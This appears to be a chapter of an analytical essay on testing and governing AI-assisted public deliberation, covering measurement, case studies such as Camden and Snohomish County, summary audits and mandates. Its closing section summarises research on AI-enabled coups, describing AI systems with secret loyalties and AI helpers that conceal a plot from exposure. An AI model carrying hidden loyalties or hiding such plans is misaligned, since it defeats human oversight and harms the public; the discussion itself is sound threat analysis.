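Anyone planning to rely on an AI delegate, a mediator or a discussion platform in a crisis should test it first. Organisers often only ask participants whether they liked the process. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, warn that satisfaction can conflict with good deliberation, because people may prefer a system that agrees with them to one that challenges them. They want researchers to judge the software by how informed and representative the discussion is, which takes several separate measurements.

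### What to measure

Organisers can measure what participants learn by giving them a quiz before and after the discussion, but should correct the scores for guessing. People who know nothing will get a question with four options right a quarter of the time. If 40 per cent answer correctly before and 70 per cent after, about 20 per cent knew the answer at the start and 60 per cent at the end, a gain of 40 points. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies in which participants learned a lot, though much of that evidence comes from Fishkin and his collaborators. The quiz should include facts that each side considers important, or people could score well by learning only one side's case.

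Changes of opinion are easy to miss in totals. Suppose 100 of the restart panel's 200 members favour outside inspections at the start. If 30 of them change their minds and 30 opponents move the other way, support is still 50 per cent, although 60 people have switched. Organisers should therefore compare each person's answers before and after the process. A large change isn't necessarily a sign of success, since a misleading briefing can also change people's minds.

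Software can record how long each person speaks. If the shares in a group of five are 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, 30 per cent of the total speaking time would have to move from the most talkative person to the three quietest for everyone to have an equal 20 per cent. Influence is harder to measure, because someone who speaks for one minute may raise the objection that changes the final text. An organiser can record who proposed each amendment that passed and see whether, for example, graduates proposed 70 per cent of them while making up 40 per cent of the panel. That could mean that people deferred to graduates, or that graduates proposed better amendments. Hiding the proposers' names in a random half of the groups would help to show which.

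Organisers should measure participants' endorsement of the result with a private vote on the final text. They should also report how many people left before the vote, since those who disliked the process are probably more likely to leave.

The last group to ask is people who didn't take part. They haven't heard the arguments, so a panel that changes its mind may end up further from their views than it began. An organiser could show the restart panel's conditions to a random sample of the public, telling half that 200 people chosen by lot wrote them and the other half that officials did. In an advance experiment, both descriptions can be true, because officials can agree to put their names to the same text. The answers of people who dislike the conditions matter most. Enríquez and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they think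 the process was fair.

### Experiments, field trials and pilots

The same measurements can support very different conclusions depending on how the organiser sets up the test.

| Design | What the organiser does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Recruits volunteers and randomly varies one feature of the process | Whether that feature made a difference | Usually nothing depends on the result |
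| Randomised field trial | Uses a lottery to decide which people or places take part in a real process | Whether the process made a difference in real conditions | Needs many people or places, and a convener who accepts the lottery |
| Before-and-after pilot | Runs the process and surveys participants at the start and end | Whether people turn up, what it costs and what breaks | Can't separate the effect of the process from other causes |

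The Habermas Machine experiments are an example of the first type. A pilot is more informative with a control group, like the one in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's deliberation on Colorado's AI law. However, the participants and the control group may differ from the start unless people are assigned to them by lottery.

Even a well-run field trial can underestimate the effect of a process. If panel members talk to neighbours in the control group, both groups will change and the difference between them will shrink. Enríquez and colleagues note that deliberation sometimes affects people in participants' social networks. Randomly assigning whole towns to each group reduces this problem, but a trial with 20 towns per group has only 40 units to compare, however many people live in them.

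### Why 1,000 people can count as 714

A similar problem arises inside any process that uses small groups. One persuasive person in a group of five may change the minds of the other four, so the group doesn't provide five independent pieces of evidence. Statisticians describe this with the within-group correlation, *ρ*, which is the share of the variation in people's answers that is due to differences between groups. At 0, members of a group are no more alike than strangers. At 1, everyone in a group gives the same answer. For groups of *m* people,

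effective number of people = number of people / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

With a within-group correlation of 0.1, 1,000 people in groups of five count as 1,000 / 1.4, or about 714 independent participants. The margin of error rises from 3.1 to 3.7 percentage points. In groups of ten, the same 1,000 people would count as only 526. If an organiser gives half the groups of five an AI mediator and the other half a human one, a difference of less than about seven points in support for the result could be due to chance.

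The loss is much greater if all participants' responses are correlated. Suppose everyone at an event hears the same experts, which creates a correlation of just 0.02 between their responses. For predicting how the process would turn out with other experts, 1,000 participants then count as 48 independent people, and 10,000 count as 50. The number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, because adding participants doesn't show what a different set of experts would have done. An organiser with 1,000 volunteers can therefore learn more about a process by holding ten separate events of 100 people, with different experts at each, which would count as about 336 people.

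The correlations here are only examples. Organisers should estimate the actual correlation from a pilot before deciding how many groups they need, and recalculate if they link the groups during the discussions.

### Deliberate Lab

Running hundreds of groups at once used to require a lot of programming. Deliberate Lab, an open-source platform built mostly by Google researchers, lets experimenters assemble a study from ready-made steps such as a group chat, a questionnaire and a vote. Experimenters can also add language models as participants or mediators. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate Lab*, report that the platform's first year of public use produced 597 experiments and 9,195 participant entries. Many of the experiments were rehearsals, and 74 per cent of the 222 from the last six months had no participants.

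In one of the largest studies, psychologists recruited 1,000 people to investigate whether gender affects who becomes a leader, and randomly divided them into 250 groups of four, each with two men and two people who weren't men. The groups discussed which items would be most useful after a shipwreck, then elected a leader, whose score on a task determined everyone's payout. In half the groups, people could see each other's gender, while in the other half they saw animal names and pictures instead. If men won more often when gender was visible, seeing it would probably be the cause, because little else differed between the two sets of groups. Qian and colleagues describe the study to demonstrate the platform and don't report who won.

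The experiment had 1,000 participants, but they deliberated only in small groups. If responses within a group had a correlation of 0.1, the participants would provide as much information as 769 independent people. The effective sample is even smaller for the main question, because each group elects only one leader, which leaves 125 elections to compare with another 125. If men won 60 per cent of the first set and 50 per cent of the second, the 10-point difference could still be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 12 points.

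Participants who leave halfway are another problem. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of dropping out, 19 per cent of groups of four will lose at least one member, as will 40 per cent of groups of ten. Over the year, experimenters on the platform removed 393 participants. They also sent 527 attention checks, of which participants passed 75 per cent. Removing inattentive people keeps a discussion going, but it also makes the process look better than it would with ordinary citizens, some of whom will be distracted. Analysts should at least report results that include everyone the lottery assigned to a group.

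The platform handles only text, so it can't test Stanford's video discussions. But it would suit several of the experiments suggested earlier, such as giving an AI assistant to a random half of the groups.

### We the People

We the People, the national conversation inspired by Bowling Green, had a much more diverse set of participants than most experiments but no comparison group. Jigsaw ran it with the Napolitan Institute, which the pollster Scott Rasmussen founded. In Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026), Rasmussen writes that 2,409 people took part, with at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts. They answered questions about freedom and equality in their own words, responded to each other's views and voted on statements that AI had drawn from the conversation.

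In the best-known result, the share of participants who felt heard by fellow Americans rose from 40 per cent at the start to 68 per cent after an hour, as Jigsaw's chief executive, Yasmin Green, told Albergotti (2025) in *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling*. The hour was probably spread over more than one sitting. The Napolitan Institute (2025) counts 2,700 participant hours, or about 67 minutes per participant, and people had to complete three rounds in a conversation that lasted just over five weeks, according to Power 107's *AI polling*, a news report on a local radio station's website.

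The 28-point rise is large, but neither organisation reports a control group, so it isn't clear how much came from exchanging views. Being paid to write about your beliefs may make you feel heard even if nobody replies. Organisers could test this by asking a random half of the participants to write for the same time and pay without seeing anyone else's answers. If the share who felt heard rose from 40 to 60 per cent in that group, the exchange would account for eight of the 28 points.

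Dropouts can also raise the share of participants who feel heard. Suppose 3,000 people started, 1,200 of them felt heard, and 591 of those who didn't feel heard then left. The share who felt heard would rise from 40 to about 50 per cent, although nobody had changed their mind. An organiser can avoid this error by comparing the same people's answers before and after.

Other figures come only from the end of the process. The Napolitan Institute reports that 94 per cent of participants felt represented in the conversation, and Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* adds that nearly 80 per cent felt they better understood other people's points of view. The organisers could have tested whether participants could explain other people's views to those people's satisfaction, which would be stronger evidence of understanding than participants' feeling that they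 understood.

In April 2026, the Napolitan Institute published a declaration of 27 shared ideals. To be included, a statement needed approval from the participants representing at least two-thirds of the districts. If a district approved a statement whenever three of its five participants did, 60 per cent support spread evenly across the country would usually have been enough, because each district would have had a 68 per cent chance of approving. Most of the 27 statements had over 80 per cent agreement.

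The wording probably made agreement easier. One statement says that the law should apply to everyone in the same way, which people can support while disagreeing about almost every actual law. Power 107 reports that an audience member at the launch asked where participants would have stood on gun control, immigration and the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Rasmussen didn't answer her question, replying instead that participants had been shocked by how much common ground they found. A second conversation on those subjects would answer it.

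### Waves in Camden

Waves, a method developed by the British think tank Demos and its partners, alternates between a large group from the public and a small panel. The London borough of Camden was the first to try it, on care for adults who are old, ill or disabled. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes four phases.

| Phase | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | Over 1,200 residents | Wrote what would matter most to them if they needed care, and voted on other answers (11 minutes on average) |
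| November–December 2025 | 41 of the 50 people invited by lot | Heard experts, ranked ten priorities and proposed actions |
| January–February 2026 | 564 residents | Read a summary and said what the panel should consider next (about 10 minutes) |
| February–March 2026 | 30 of the 41 | Heard more experts and wrote what they expected of the council, central government and others (12 hours) |

Going back to the public in the third phase mattered because only 26 per cent of the participants had taken part in the first. But about half of the 1,123 people who started the third phase didn't finish it. Residents were also asked what the panel should consider, not whether they would accept its conclusions.

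The panel voted on five sets of expectations, which received between 83 and 97 per cent support, above the 73 per cent threshold the members had chosen for consensus. In a survey afterwards, 93 per cent said the outcome fairly reflected the discussion. If all 30 answered, that is 28 people, or 56 per cent of the 50 originally invited. The council attributes the later dropouts mostly to changes in people's lives. If so, the 93 per cent figure may be fair, but readers need both figures to judge.

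The software, an audio discussion tool called PSi, performed much worse than the panel. It was meant to let small groups run themselves. Demos reports that some groups initially sat in silence, although they improved with practice. Between 83 and 93 per cent of participants said they had opportunities to share their views in these sessions, but one participant noticed that two others had hardly spoken. A record of speaking time would have shown how common this was.

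PSi also had trouble with the large number of proposed actions. Panel members had suggested 142, which the organisers condensed to 71. Over four ten-minute rounds, the software gave each group a subset to discuss and eliminated the least popular ideas. Participants may never have discussed some of the 71. The council has more confidence in the ranking of the ten priorities, which more of the panel had considered, and calls the ranking of actions premature.

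There were other technical disappointments. The council didn't use Remesh's predicted votes, because the company hadn't resolved some technical questions. Staff had to check PSi's AI analysis by hand. Hardly anyone used KnowMore, an AI tool that answered questions from a fixed set of documents. By the last phase, the panel was meeting only on Zoom.

These findings are probably the most useful part of the trial, since another organiser can now avoid the same problems. The trial provides less evidence about savings. Camden's delivery budget of £31,500 excludes the time of council and Demos staff, which the software was supposed to reduce.

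The council reports no control group either, though it could easily have had one. Nearly 800 people from the first phase had offered to take part again, and the Sortition Foundation drew 50 of them. It could have drawn a second matching group and asked its members the same questions in March without inviting them to the sessions. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points, which is small enough to test the council's most striking result, that 83 per cent of the panel felt their perspective on their own role in care had changed a lot.

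In Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), a July report to the borough's leaders, officials credit the large turnout to outreach through local organisations more than to technology. They still prefer in-person or hybrid meetings. Demos also planned a trial in South Staffordshire, where a more rural population might find online meetings more convenient.

### Auditing an AI summary

Camden's staff had good reason to check the AI's work. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports one of the largest tests of AI summaries so far. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five language models summarise samples of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion, then rated a summary on how well it represented them, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for policymaking.

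The researchers then asked language models to rate the same summaries. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A small model trained on the human ratings reached about 0.48, which still leaves a lot of disagreement. This is another reason to be cautious about the AI judges' scores for Habermolt.

Using the trained model as the judge, the researchers tested 18 language models and found that their summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions. The order of the opinions also affected the results. The judge's correlation of 0.48 is too low to establish whether any one summary is fair, but a pattern across so many models is worth taking seriously.

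An organiser can audit a summary in four ways.

Auditors check whether the contributions linked to each sentence of a summary support it. A claim such as "most participants want inspections" also needs a count. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes a more structured check, which links the arguments in a debate and in its summary to the same proposals and compares them. This could reveal when a summary mentions a proposal but omits the reason for it.

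Tracing a summary's claims back to the contributions doesn't reveal omissions, so auditors must also start from the contributions. They could draw 200 at random and check whether the summary covers each one. If it covers all 200, the share of contributions missing from the summary is probably below 1.5 per cent. A summary of the 2,235 priorities that Camden's residents submitted could still be missing about 34. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) raises the related question of whose voices a summary leaves out. An organiser can answer it by comparing omission rates across groups.

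As with the AI mediator's drafts, organisers should **repeat the summary** with models from several companies, putting the contributions in a different order each time. If "wait for the official inquiry" appears in three of ten summaries, its inclusion in the published one was partly luck. A claim that appears in all ten is more reliable, but the models may have been trained on similar data and may all omit the same things.

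**Planting known views** tests for shared blind spots. An auditor takes a copy of the data, so that false opinions never enter the real process, and adds a view that nobody expressed. For the restart decision, the view might be that the company should compensate the firms it attacked before it resumes training. The auditor writes 30 versions in different styles, mixes them with 970 real contributions and runs the summary 20 times. If the view appears in 12 of the summaries, the system catches a concern held by 3 per cent of people about 60 per cent of the time, give or take 21 percentage points. The auditor can repeat this with 10 and 50 versions to find out how common a view must be before the summary reliably includes it. Some versions should be in dialect or clumsy prose, which models may handle badly.

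Organisers could show each participant their own contribution next to the sentence that is supposed to cover it, and ask whether it does. This takes about a minute per person. They should then look at who objected. In We the People, 6 per cent of participants, about 145 people, didn't say they felt represented. That is an excellent result if they were spread evenly across groups, but if they all came from a minority of 200, the conversation failed nearly three-quarters of that minority.

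Organisers should decide before the process starts which audit results would make them rewrite the summary. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away a bad audit, especially on day 13 of a 14-day plan. Auditors could trace claims and rerun the models in a day or two if they are ready. The test with planted views can take place weeks earlier, using old contributions on a similar subject.

### High stakes, hostility and haste

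Most of this evidence comes from low-stakes settings. Participants in We the People discussed ideals, and Camden's leaders were asked to note the panel's expectations but did not have to carry them out. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge a gap between what AI mediation can do now and its use in real public decisions. People may listen less generously when they could lose their jobs or a company could lose billions. An organiser could raise the stakes gradually, for example by letting a panel spend £100,000 of public money before asking one to decide whether an AI company may restart its training.

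Deliberate trickery is also rare in these trials, though Qian and colleagues mention participants who paste in answers written by AI. Organisers could pay a few people to try to manipulate a rehearsal. Everyone else would consent beforehand, knowing that this might happen but not who was doing it. The manipulators could flood the process with proposals or try the tricks that can mislead an AI mediator. If three people out of 200 can change the result, the process isn't ready for a dispute involving a company with thousands of employees and a lot to lose.

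Fast deliberation has had little testing too. Camden's process took 170 days, and its weakest result came from a hurried step, the ranking of 71 actions. Under the fourteen-day plan, participants might have to deal with several hundred conditions. A regulator could test the plan on a past accident by giving one panel two weeks and another, drawn by the same lottery, three months. If the panels reached different conclusions, comparing their reasons would show what the faster one had missed.

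The least tested condition is thousands of people deliberating together. In the largest exercises so far, participants have talked in separate small groups, or written and voted individually while seeing a sample of what others wrote. A fair test would need several events at each of three sizes (50, 500 and 5,000 people), all on the same question, with volunteers assigned to events at random. As the calculation for connected groups shows, a single event with 5,000 people would provide little more than one observation, however well it went.

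## Connecting the result to a decision

However well a panel deliberates, somebody else usually decides what happens next, so a lot depends on what the mandate promises.

### From advice to a binding decision

Under the weakest mandate, participants give advice and the convener is free to ignore it. A stronger mandate requires the convener to reply publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date. The convener can still refuse every recommendation, but an official who has to explain in writing why outside inspections are unnecessary needs a reason that can withstand public scrutiny. Under a still stronger mandate, the convener promises that recommendations will take effect unless it vetoes them on grounds it announced beforehand. Under the strongest mandate, recommendations take effect and the convener cannot veto them.

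Vague promises about how an assembly's proposals will be used lead to disputes later. In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron told France's citizens' convention on climate that its proposals would go forward "without filter". Its 150 members, chosen by lot, sent him 149 proposals. He refused three, and critics accused him of breaking his word. There would have been less to argue about if he had said at the outset how many he might refuse and why.

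*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks such arrangements on a scale called the Democracy Levels. Control passes step by step from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or regulator, to a democratic process. The idea comes from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes from the driver to the machine. The right-hand column applies the levels to the AI company's restart.

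| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The regulator writes the restart conditions alone. |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A panel recommends conditions and the regulator uses the ones it likes. |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The panel's conditions take effect unless the regulator amends or vetoes them under rules it set in advance. |
| 3 | Makes the decision | The regulator must impose the conditions if they are lawful, feasible and within the question. |
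| 4 | Starts automatically | Any pause after an accident triggers a panel with binding powers. |
| 5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies that check one another also decide when panels meet and how they work. |

A duty to reply has no level of its own and would count as level 1, the same as a report that nobody answers, although the two feel very different to an official who has to reply by a deadline.

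The scale also assumes that an authority gives up its veto before it gives up control over when panels meet. The fourteen-day plan reverses this order, since an accident starts the process automatically but the regulator may still refuse the panel's advice. This order is sensible for a new process because a regulator may not be ready to obey an untested panel, but it can easily agree not to choose which accidents the public hears about.

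### When a process deserves more power

Ovadya and colleagues warn that an authority moving to a higher level too fast may bind itself to a badly made decision, so they list thirteen criteria for judging whether a process is ready.

Six are about the process: whether it is representative, informed and deliberative, whether its decisions are substantial enough to act on, whether it can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can understand and check it. Three are about the authority, which must build the process into its normal work, commit to the result, and be technically and legally able to keep that commitment. The remaining four are about everyone else. The public has to know about the process and be willing to take part, watchdogs have to monitor what happens, and the people affected have to accept it as legitimate.

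A regulator often lacks the legal power to promise that it will follow the group's decision. If a statute gives the decision to the regulator, a court may well object to a promise to obey 200 people chosen by lot. Level 2 avoids most of this difficulty because the regulator keeps a veto. A company's board is freer to promise to obey the group, but it can usually withdraw the promise more easily too.

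Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions on individual posts, shows that power and quality don't always go together. Ovadya and colleagues put those rulings at level 4 because they are binding and the board makes them regularly. The board's broader policy advice isn't binding, so it is at level 1. The board wasn't designed to represent the public. Participants in Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative, but the forums have only level 1 influence. Some of the paper's co-authors work at Meta or at Remesh, which sells deliberation software, though the paper gives both of Meta's advisory processes a low rating.

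The framework leaves open which decisions should go to the public, but Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for doing so is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, they can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. The restart decision meets all three conditions. Hugging Face never agreed to be part of OpenAI's test and couldn't have opted out of being hacked.

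### vTaiwan and the taxi rules

In 2015, Uber was running a ride service in Taiwan with drivers who had no taxi licence. vTaiwan's volunteers put the dispute to the public on Polis, then took the statements with the broadest support to a live-streamed meeting of Uber, taxi companies and officials. Uber's supporters and opponents agreed on more than expected, including that passengers should be insured and ordinary taxis should improve. The following year, the transport ministry created a new class of taxi that passengers could book by app and that didn't have to be yellow.

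The new rule was close to what participants had agreed on, but it didn't settle the dispute with Uber. Parliament sharply raised the fines for unlicensed services, and Uber left in February 2017. It returned two months later, working with licensed car-rental companies. The consultation probably shaped the rule, but the state had to use fines to make Uber follow it.

By 2018, vTaiwan's organisers had counted 26 issues and reported that more than 80 per cent, or at least 21, had led to government action, which can mean anything from a new law to a guideline. Issues tended to go ahead only when a ministry was willing to take part, which favoured subjects on which officials already wanted to act. Nobody knows how many of the 21 would have had the same outcome without vTaiwan.

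Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, called it a tiger without teeth because the government had no obligation to follow its results. Officials could also stop bringing it questions, and after 2018 they largely did. Taiwan's official petition site, Join, requires the responsible ministry to answer within two months if a petition gets 5,000 signatures. Officials therefore have a stronger duty to reply on Join than on vTaiwan, even though Join involves less deliberation and signing a petition involves none.

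### From a fraud assembly to a law

Taiwan held an online assembly on fraudulent adverts in March 2024, and parliament passed an anti-fraud law in July. The law requires large advertising platforms to verify who is paying for an advert and to remove fraudulent adverts quickly once notified. Platforms that don't can be liable for victims' losses. The assembly's participants had supported similar measures.

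Four months is very fast, which suggests that much of the work was already under way. A 2023 amendment had made platforms responsible for fraudulent investment adverts, so officials knew roughly what they wanted before the 447 participants met. Tang's own ministry ran the assembly, and Tang has since been the main source for accounts of its success.

The assembly's most likely contribution was political. No party had a majority in parliament, and the platforms had reason to resist being held liable. It would have helped wavering legislators to have evidence that a cross-section of the public had considered the idea and accepted it. A researcher could find out how much it helped by comparing the draft that officials had in February with the law that passed in July.

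### Snohomish County's 35 recommendations

In July 2025, the Snohomish County council voted 3–1 to use a civic assembly to help set rules for the county's own use of AI, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). The council promised very little. In National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the organisers say the council would "formally receive" the recommendations. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, which was written with AI help, adds that the council had agreed to respond, but mentions no deadline.

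Organisers posted 15,000 letters and selected 40 residents. Of these, 32 came on the first day and 29 stayed to the end, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. Civic Marketplace sponsored that article, and its chief executive spoke to the assembly as an expert. Participants received $500 for about 40 hours. New America's total suggests much less time, 25 hours each if all 40 had stayed.

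Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that a recommendation needed 80 per cent support to pass. If all 29 participants voted, 24 had to be in favour, so any six could block a proposal. Thirty-five recommendations met this demanding threshold. The single unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem. Under others, the county would tell residents immediately when they are dealing with AI, audit its AI systems according to their risk, and have an employee check any algorithm's result that harms a resident.

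Some proposals went through hard bargaining first. One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 per cent, while others preferred a limit of 5 per cent, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

Sanford reports that Councilmember Jared Mead expected the council probably couldn't adopt all of the assembly's recommendations, but said he would be disappointed if it just filed them away. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognised the assembly's work in July, which a council can do without adopting any recommendations. New America's notice for a November 2 discussion, with Mead among the speakers, mentions the 35 recommendations but no rule resulting from them.

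It is too early to call this a failure, since an ordinance can easily take longer than a summer. But the council set no deadline for its answer, so residents can't say the answer is late.

When the council does act, the number of recommendations it adopts will be a poor measure of the assembly's influence, because some are harder to carry out than others. Jillian Youngblood, who directs the organising group, Civic Genius, considers them "pretty implementable" and says they don't include things like creating a new department. But one of the biggest is a human oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would need money and could interfere with a department's work. A notice telling residents that they are talking to a machine would cost almost nothing. If the council adopted everything except the board, it could claim 97 per cent uptake without creating the one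 body that would check whether it was following the other 34 recommendations.

An independent evaluation would help, but the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* reports that FIDE North America planned to both advise on the design of the process and evaluate it. A separate team should at least check after a year what became of each recommendation.

### What changed inside AI companies

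AI companies can act on public input faster than a county can, because they don't need to pass a law. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements with support across the opinion groups, merged similar ones and rewrote them as training instructions. Anthropic already had a "constitution", a list of principles for training its Claude models. The public's version overlapped with it by about half and put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible.

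The researchers then trained one experimental model on each list. The two did about equally well at language and maths, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on tests covering nine social categories. This showed that a company could turn public statements into a working model without making it less capable.

The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause from the exercise to train a model it released. The clause asks for answers that are accessible to people with disabilities. The change is worthwhile, but Anthropic chose which clause to use, and few people would object to it. A principle that the public wanted but the company didn't would have been a better test.

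Ovadya and colleagues consider the project arguably a step from level 0 to level 1. They argue that it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, rewrite and accept or reject the public's principles. That would have required very little of the company and would have let outsiders check whether it followed its own rules.

OpenAI also began with experiments, offering ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. One team brought together people from vTaiwan and Chatham House, a British policy institute. OpenAI said from the start that it didn't intend the experiments to bind its decisions. It later set up a team to continue the work, so the grants had a clearer effect on the company's organisation than on any model.

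OpenAI's 2025 exercise was more closely tied to a decision. About 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company reported that people mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, its staff changed some passages and left others alone. Participants worked separately, so the exercise was more a detailed survey than a deliberation, and they had no say in which disagreements the staff acted on.

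In both companies, the public supplied material and employees selected from it. An outsider can trace what went in, but can't easily tell whether a popular principle was rejected because it was unworkable, too expensive or disliked by someone at the company. Publishing every proposal that participants supported but the company refused, with a reason for each, would make this clear without reducing the company's power to decide.

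### What 51,993 answers can't settle

Anthropic (2026) has since commissioned a far larger survey, in which the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, with quotas in every state. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, which does not account for the usual weaknesses of online panels.

Respondents to this poll picked from lists, without a briefing or hearing from each other. Polling is still useful, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that is awkward for it. Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 43 per cent for independent experts.

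The results on regulation are harder to use. While 71 per cent of respondents said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, only two of eight specific areas, privacy and child safety, had majority support for more than a minimal government role. Senators on either side of a debate over strict rules could therefore accurately quote the survey in their favour. A mini-public would have had to work out what kind of involvement it wanted, and whether it still wanted that after hearing the downsides.

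When asked what would best make AI benefit humanity, 47 per cent put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, and 27 per cent included slowing development for safety. Each person had only three choices, so those who left out a slowdown may still have supported one.

Anthropic describes the survey as a baseline that it will repeat, and says that AI companies shouldn't be the only ones to set AI's direction. It calls its own policy proposals "relevant to these findings", including mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models and government power to block dangerous releases. It doesn't claim that the survey led to these proposals, and it didn't promise beforehand to do anything in particular with the answers. Surveying 52,000 people instead of 1,000 gives respondents no more power over the company, though the larger sample can make the survey look like a mandate.

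### A citizens' track for international talks

International talks on AI are even further from the public than a company or county council. The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others, in Geneva in July 2026. Campaigners used the occasion to launch a white paper proposing a citizens' track alongside the work of diplomats and experts.

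The campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, aims to make global citizen deliberation and local "community assemblies" central to international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the AI & Democracy Foundation, which develops the Democracy Levels. Connected by Data, a campaign group, is running it for now. At the end of July it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

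Local assemblies could bring in people whom a single global panel of a few hundred would almost certainly miss. But organisers will need a way to combine the assemblies' conclusions. If 500 towns hold assemblies, and 400 are in countries with well-funded civic groups, a simple count would mostly reflect who had the money to meet. Organisers could publish the results by country and set up a global panel chosen by lot to consider the disagreements.

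The mandate is a bigger difficulty because the Global Dialogue doesn't make binding rules, so a citizens' track would be advising a forum that can itself only advise. Even a unanimous recommendation might get no more than a mention in the meeting's summary. The campaign could still make the modest but useful request that each willing government commit to saying publicly, before the next session, which recommendations it accepts. Detailed answers from a few governments would be more useful than statements from many that only welcomed the citizens' contribution.

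### Telling consultation from cover

Critics fear that these exercises lend approval to decisions already made. In their view, a convener can pick a narrow question, adopt the suggestions it likes and then describe its policy as the public's choice.

People in Snohomish County saw the danger themselves. During the first weekend, they learned that the county was already using AI tools, including licence-plate cameras and software that helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. KNKX reports that one of them asked, with an expletive, "Why are we here if they're already using this". Another, Hillary Moralez, said that officials had made many decisions without public input. Jessica Rhodes complained to Sanford that facilitators kept steering the group away from AI's environmental costs. Youngblood answered that the assembly had a specific question and needed to stay on it.

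Youngblood has a point, because an assembly that discussed everything would have given the council nothing it could use. The county already uses the tools, but the exercise was not a sham, because the county could still change how it uses them or stop. That would not have been true if the council had already signed long contracts that it couldn't leave. Organisers should therefore tell participants on the first day which decisions are still open, which are closed, and when each contract comes up for renewal.

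Ovadya and colleagues reply to the critics that imperfect processes help organisations and the public build the skill to run better ones, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. They also hope their scale will expose organisations that claim to be more democratic than they are. Their reply is a good defence of a first attempt, but it gets weaker with each later one, and a company still at level 1 after its fifth exercise probably wants to stay there.

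A convener who wants political cover for a plan may not get it, because participants can say no. Two-thirds of South Australia's jury on nuclear waste rejected a plan to store the waste, and the government eventually dropped the idea. Before a process begins, an observer should ask what the convener would do if participants said no. If nobody can answer, the decision has probably already been made.

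Agreement between a panel and the regulator that convened it is hard to interpret, because the panel may endorse the regulator's plan on its merits. Counting accepted recommendations doesn't help much either, because the regulator would have adopted some of them anyway.

A sealed draft would give a better measure of the panel's influence. Before the restart panel meets, the regulator writes down the conditions it would impose on its own and leaves them with an auditor. Suppose the draft has 12 conditions and the panel recommends 20, ten of which were already in the draft. The regulator then accepts 12 of the 20, including those ten. It can report that it followed 60 per cent of the panel's advice, but it accepted only two of the ten new ideas. If the regulator also drops the draft's other two conditions because the panel found them pointless, the panel has changed the decision in a way that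 a count of accepted recommendations would miss.

An official could cheat by sealing an artificially bad draft and then appearing to listen. The auditor could make this riskier by publishing the draft afterwards, because the regulator's staff and the company would notice if it looked nothing like the plans they had been discussing.

For the fourteen-day plan, all this can fit on one page that the regulator signs before any accident. The regulator would promise to impose every condition that at least 60 per cent of the panel supports, since with 200 members a majority of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. It could refuse a condition only if a lawyer found it unenforceable or if new evidence, which it would have to publish, showed that the condition would do harm. It would have to answer by day 14, and any condition it hadn't answered by then would take effect automatically. With only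 a duty to reply, the regulator could ignore the panel by staying silent, whereas this default means it would have to reject conditions publicly.

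## Whether deliberation can keep power from concentrating

A regulator that signs such a page can still break its promise, and a company that becomes powerful enough can ignore the regulator. The panel's conditions then matter only if judges, legislators, employees or police can still make the regulator or company comply. AI could weaken all of them, but the extent depends on how power concentrates.

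### Three routes to concentrated power

A small group could use AI to seize control of a state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that anyone who wanted to take power illegally used to need many helpers, who could refuse, but AI systems could do much of their work. They are most concerned about leaders who build an AI workforce loyal to them personally, people who hide secret loyalties in systems that others then rely on, and small groups that keep the most dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and weapons design, to themselves.

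Having fewer helpers also makes a plot easier to hide. If 20 people know about it and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the plot has a 36 per cent chance of staying secret. Replacing 15 of them with AI systems that report nothing would raise that chance to 77 per cent.

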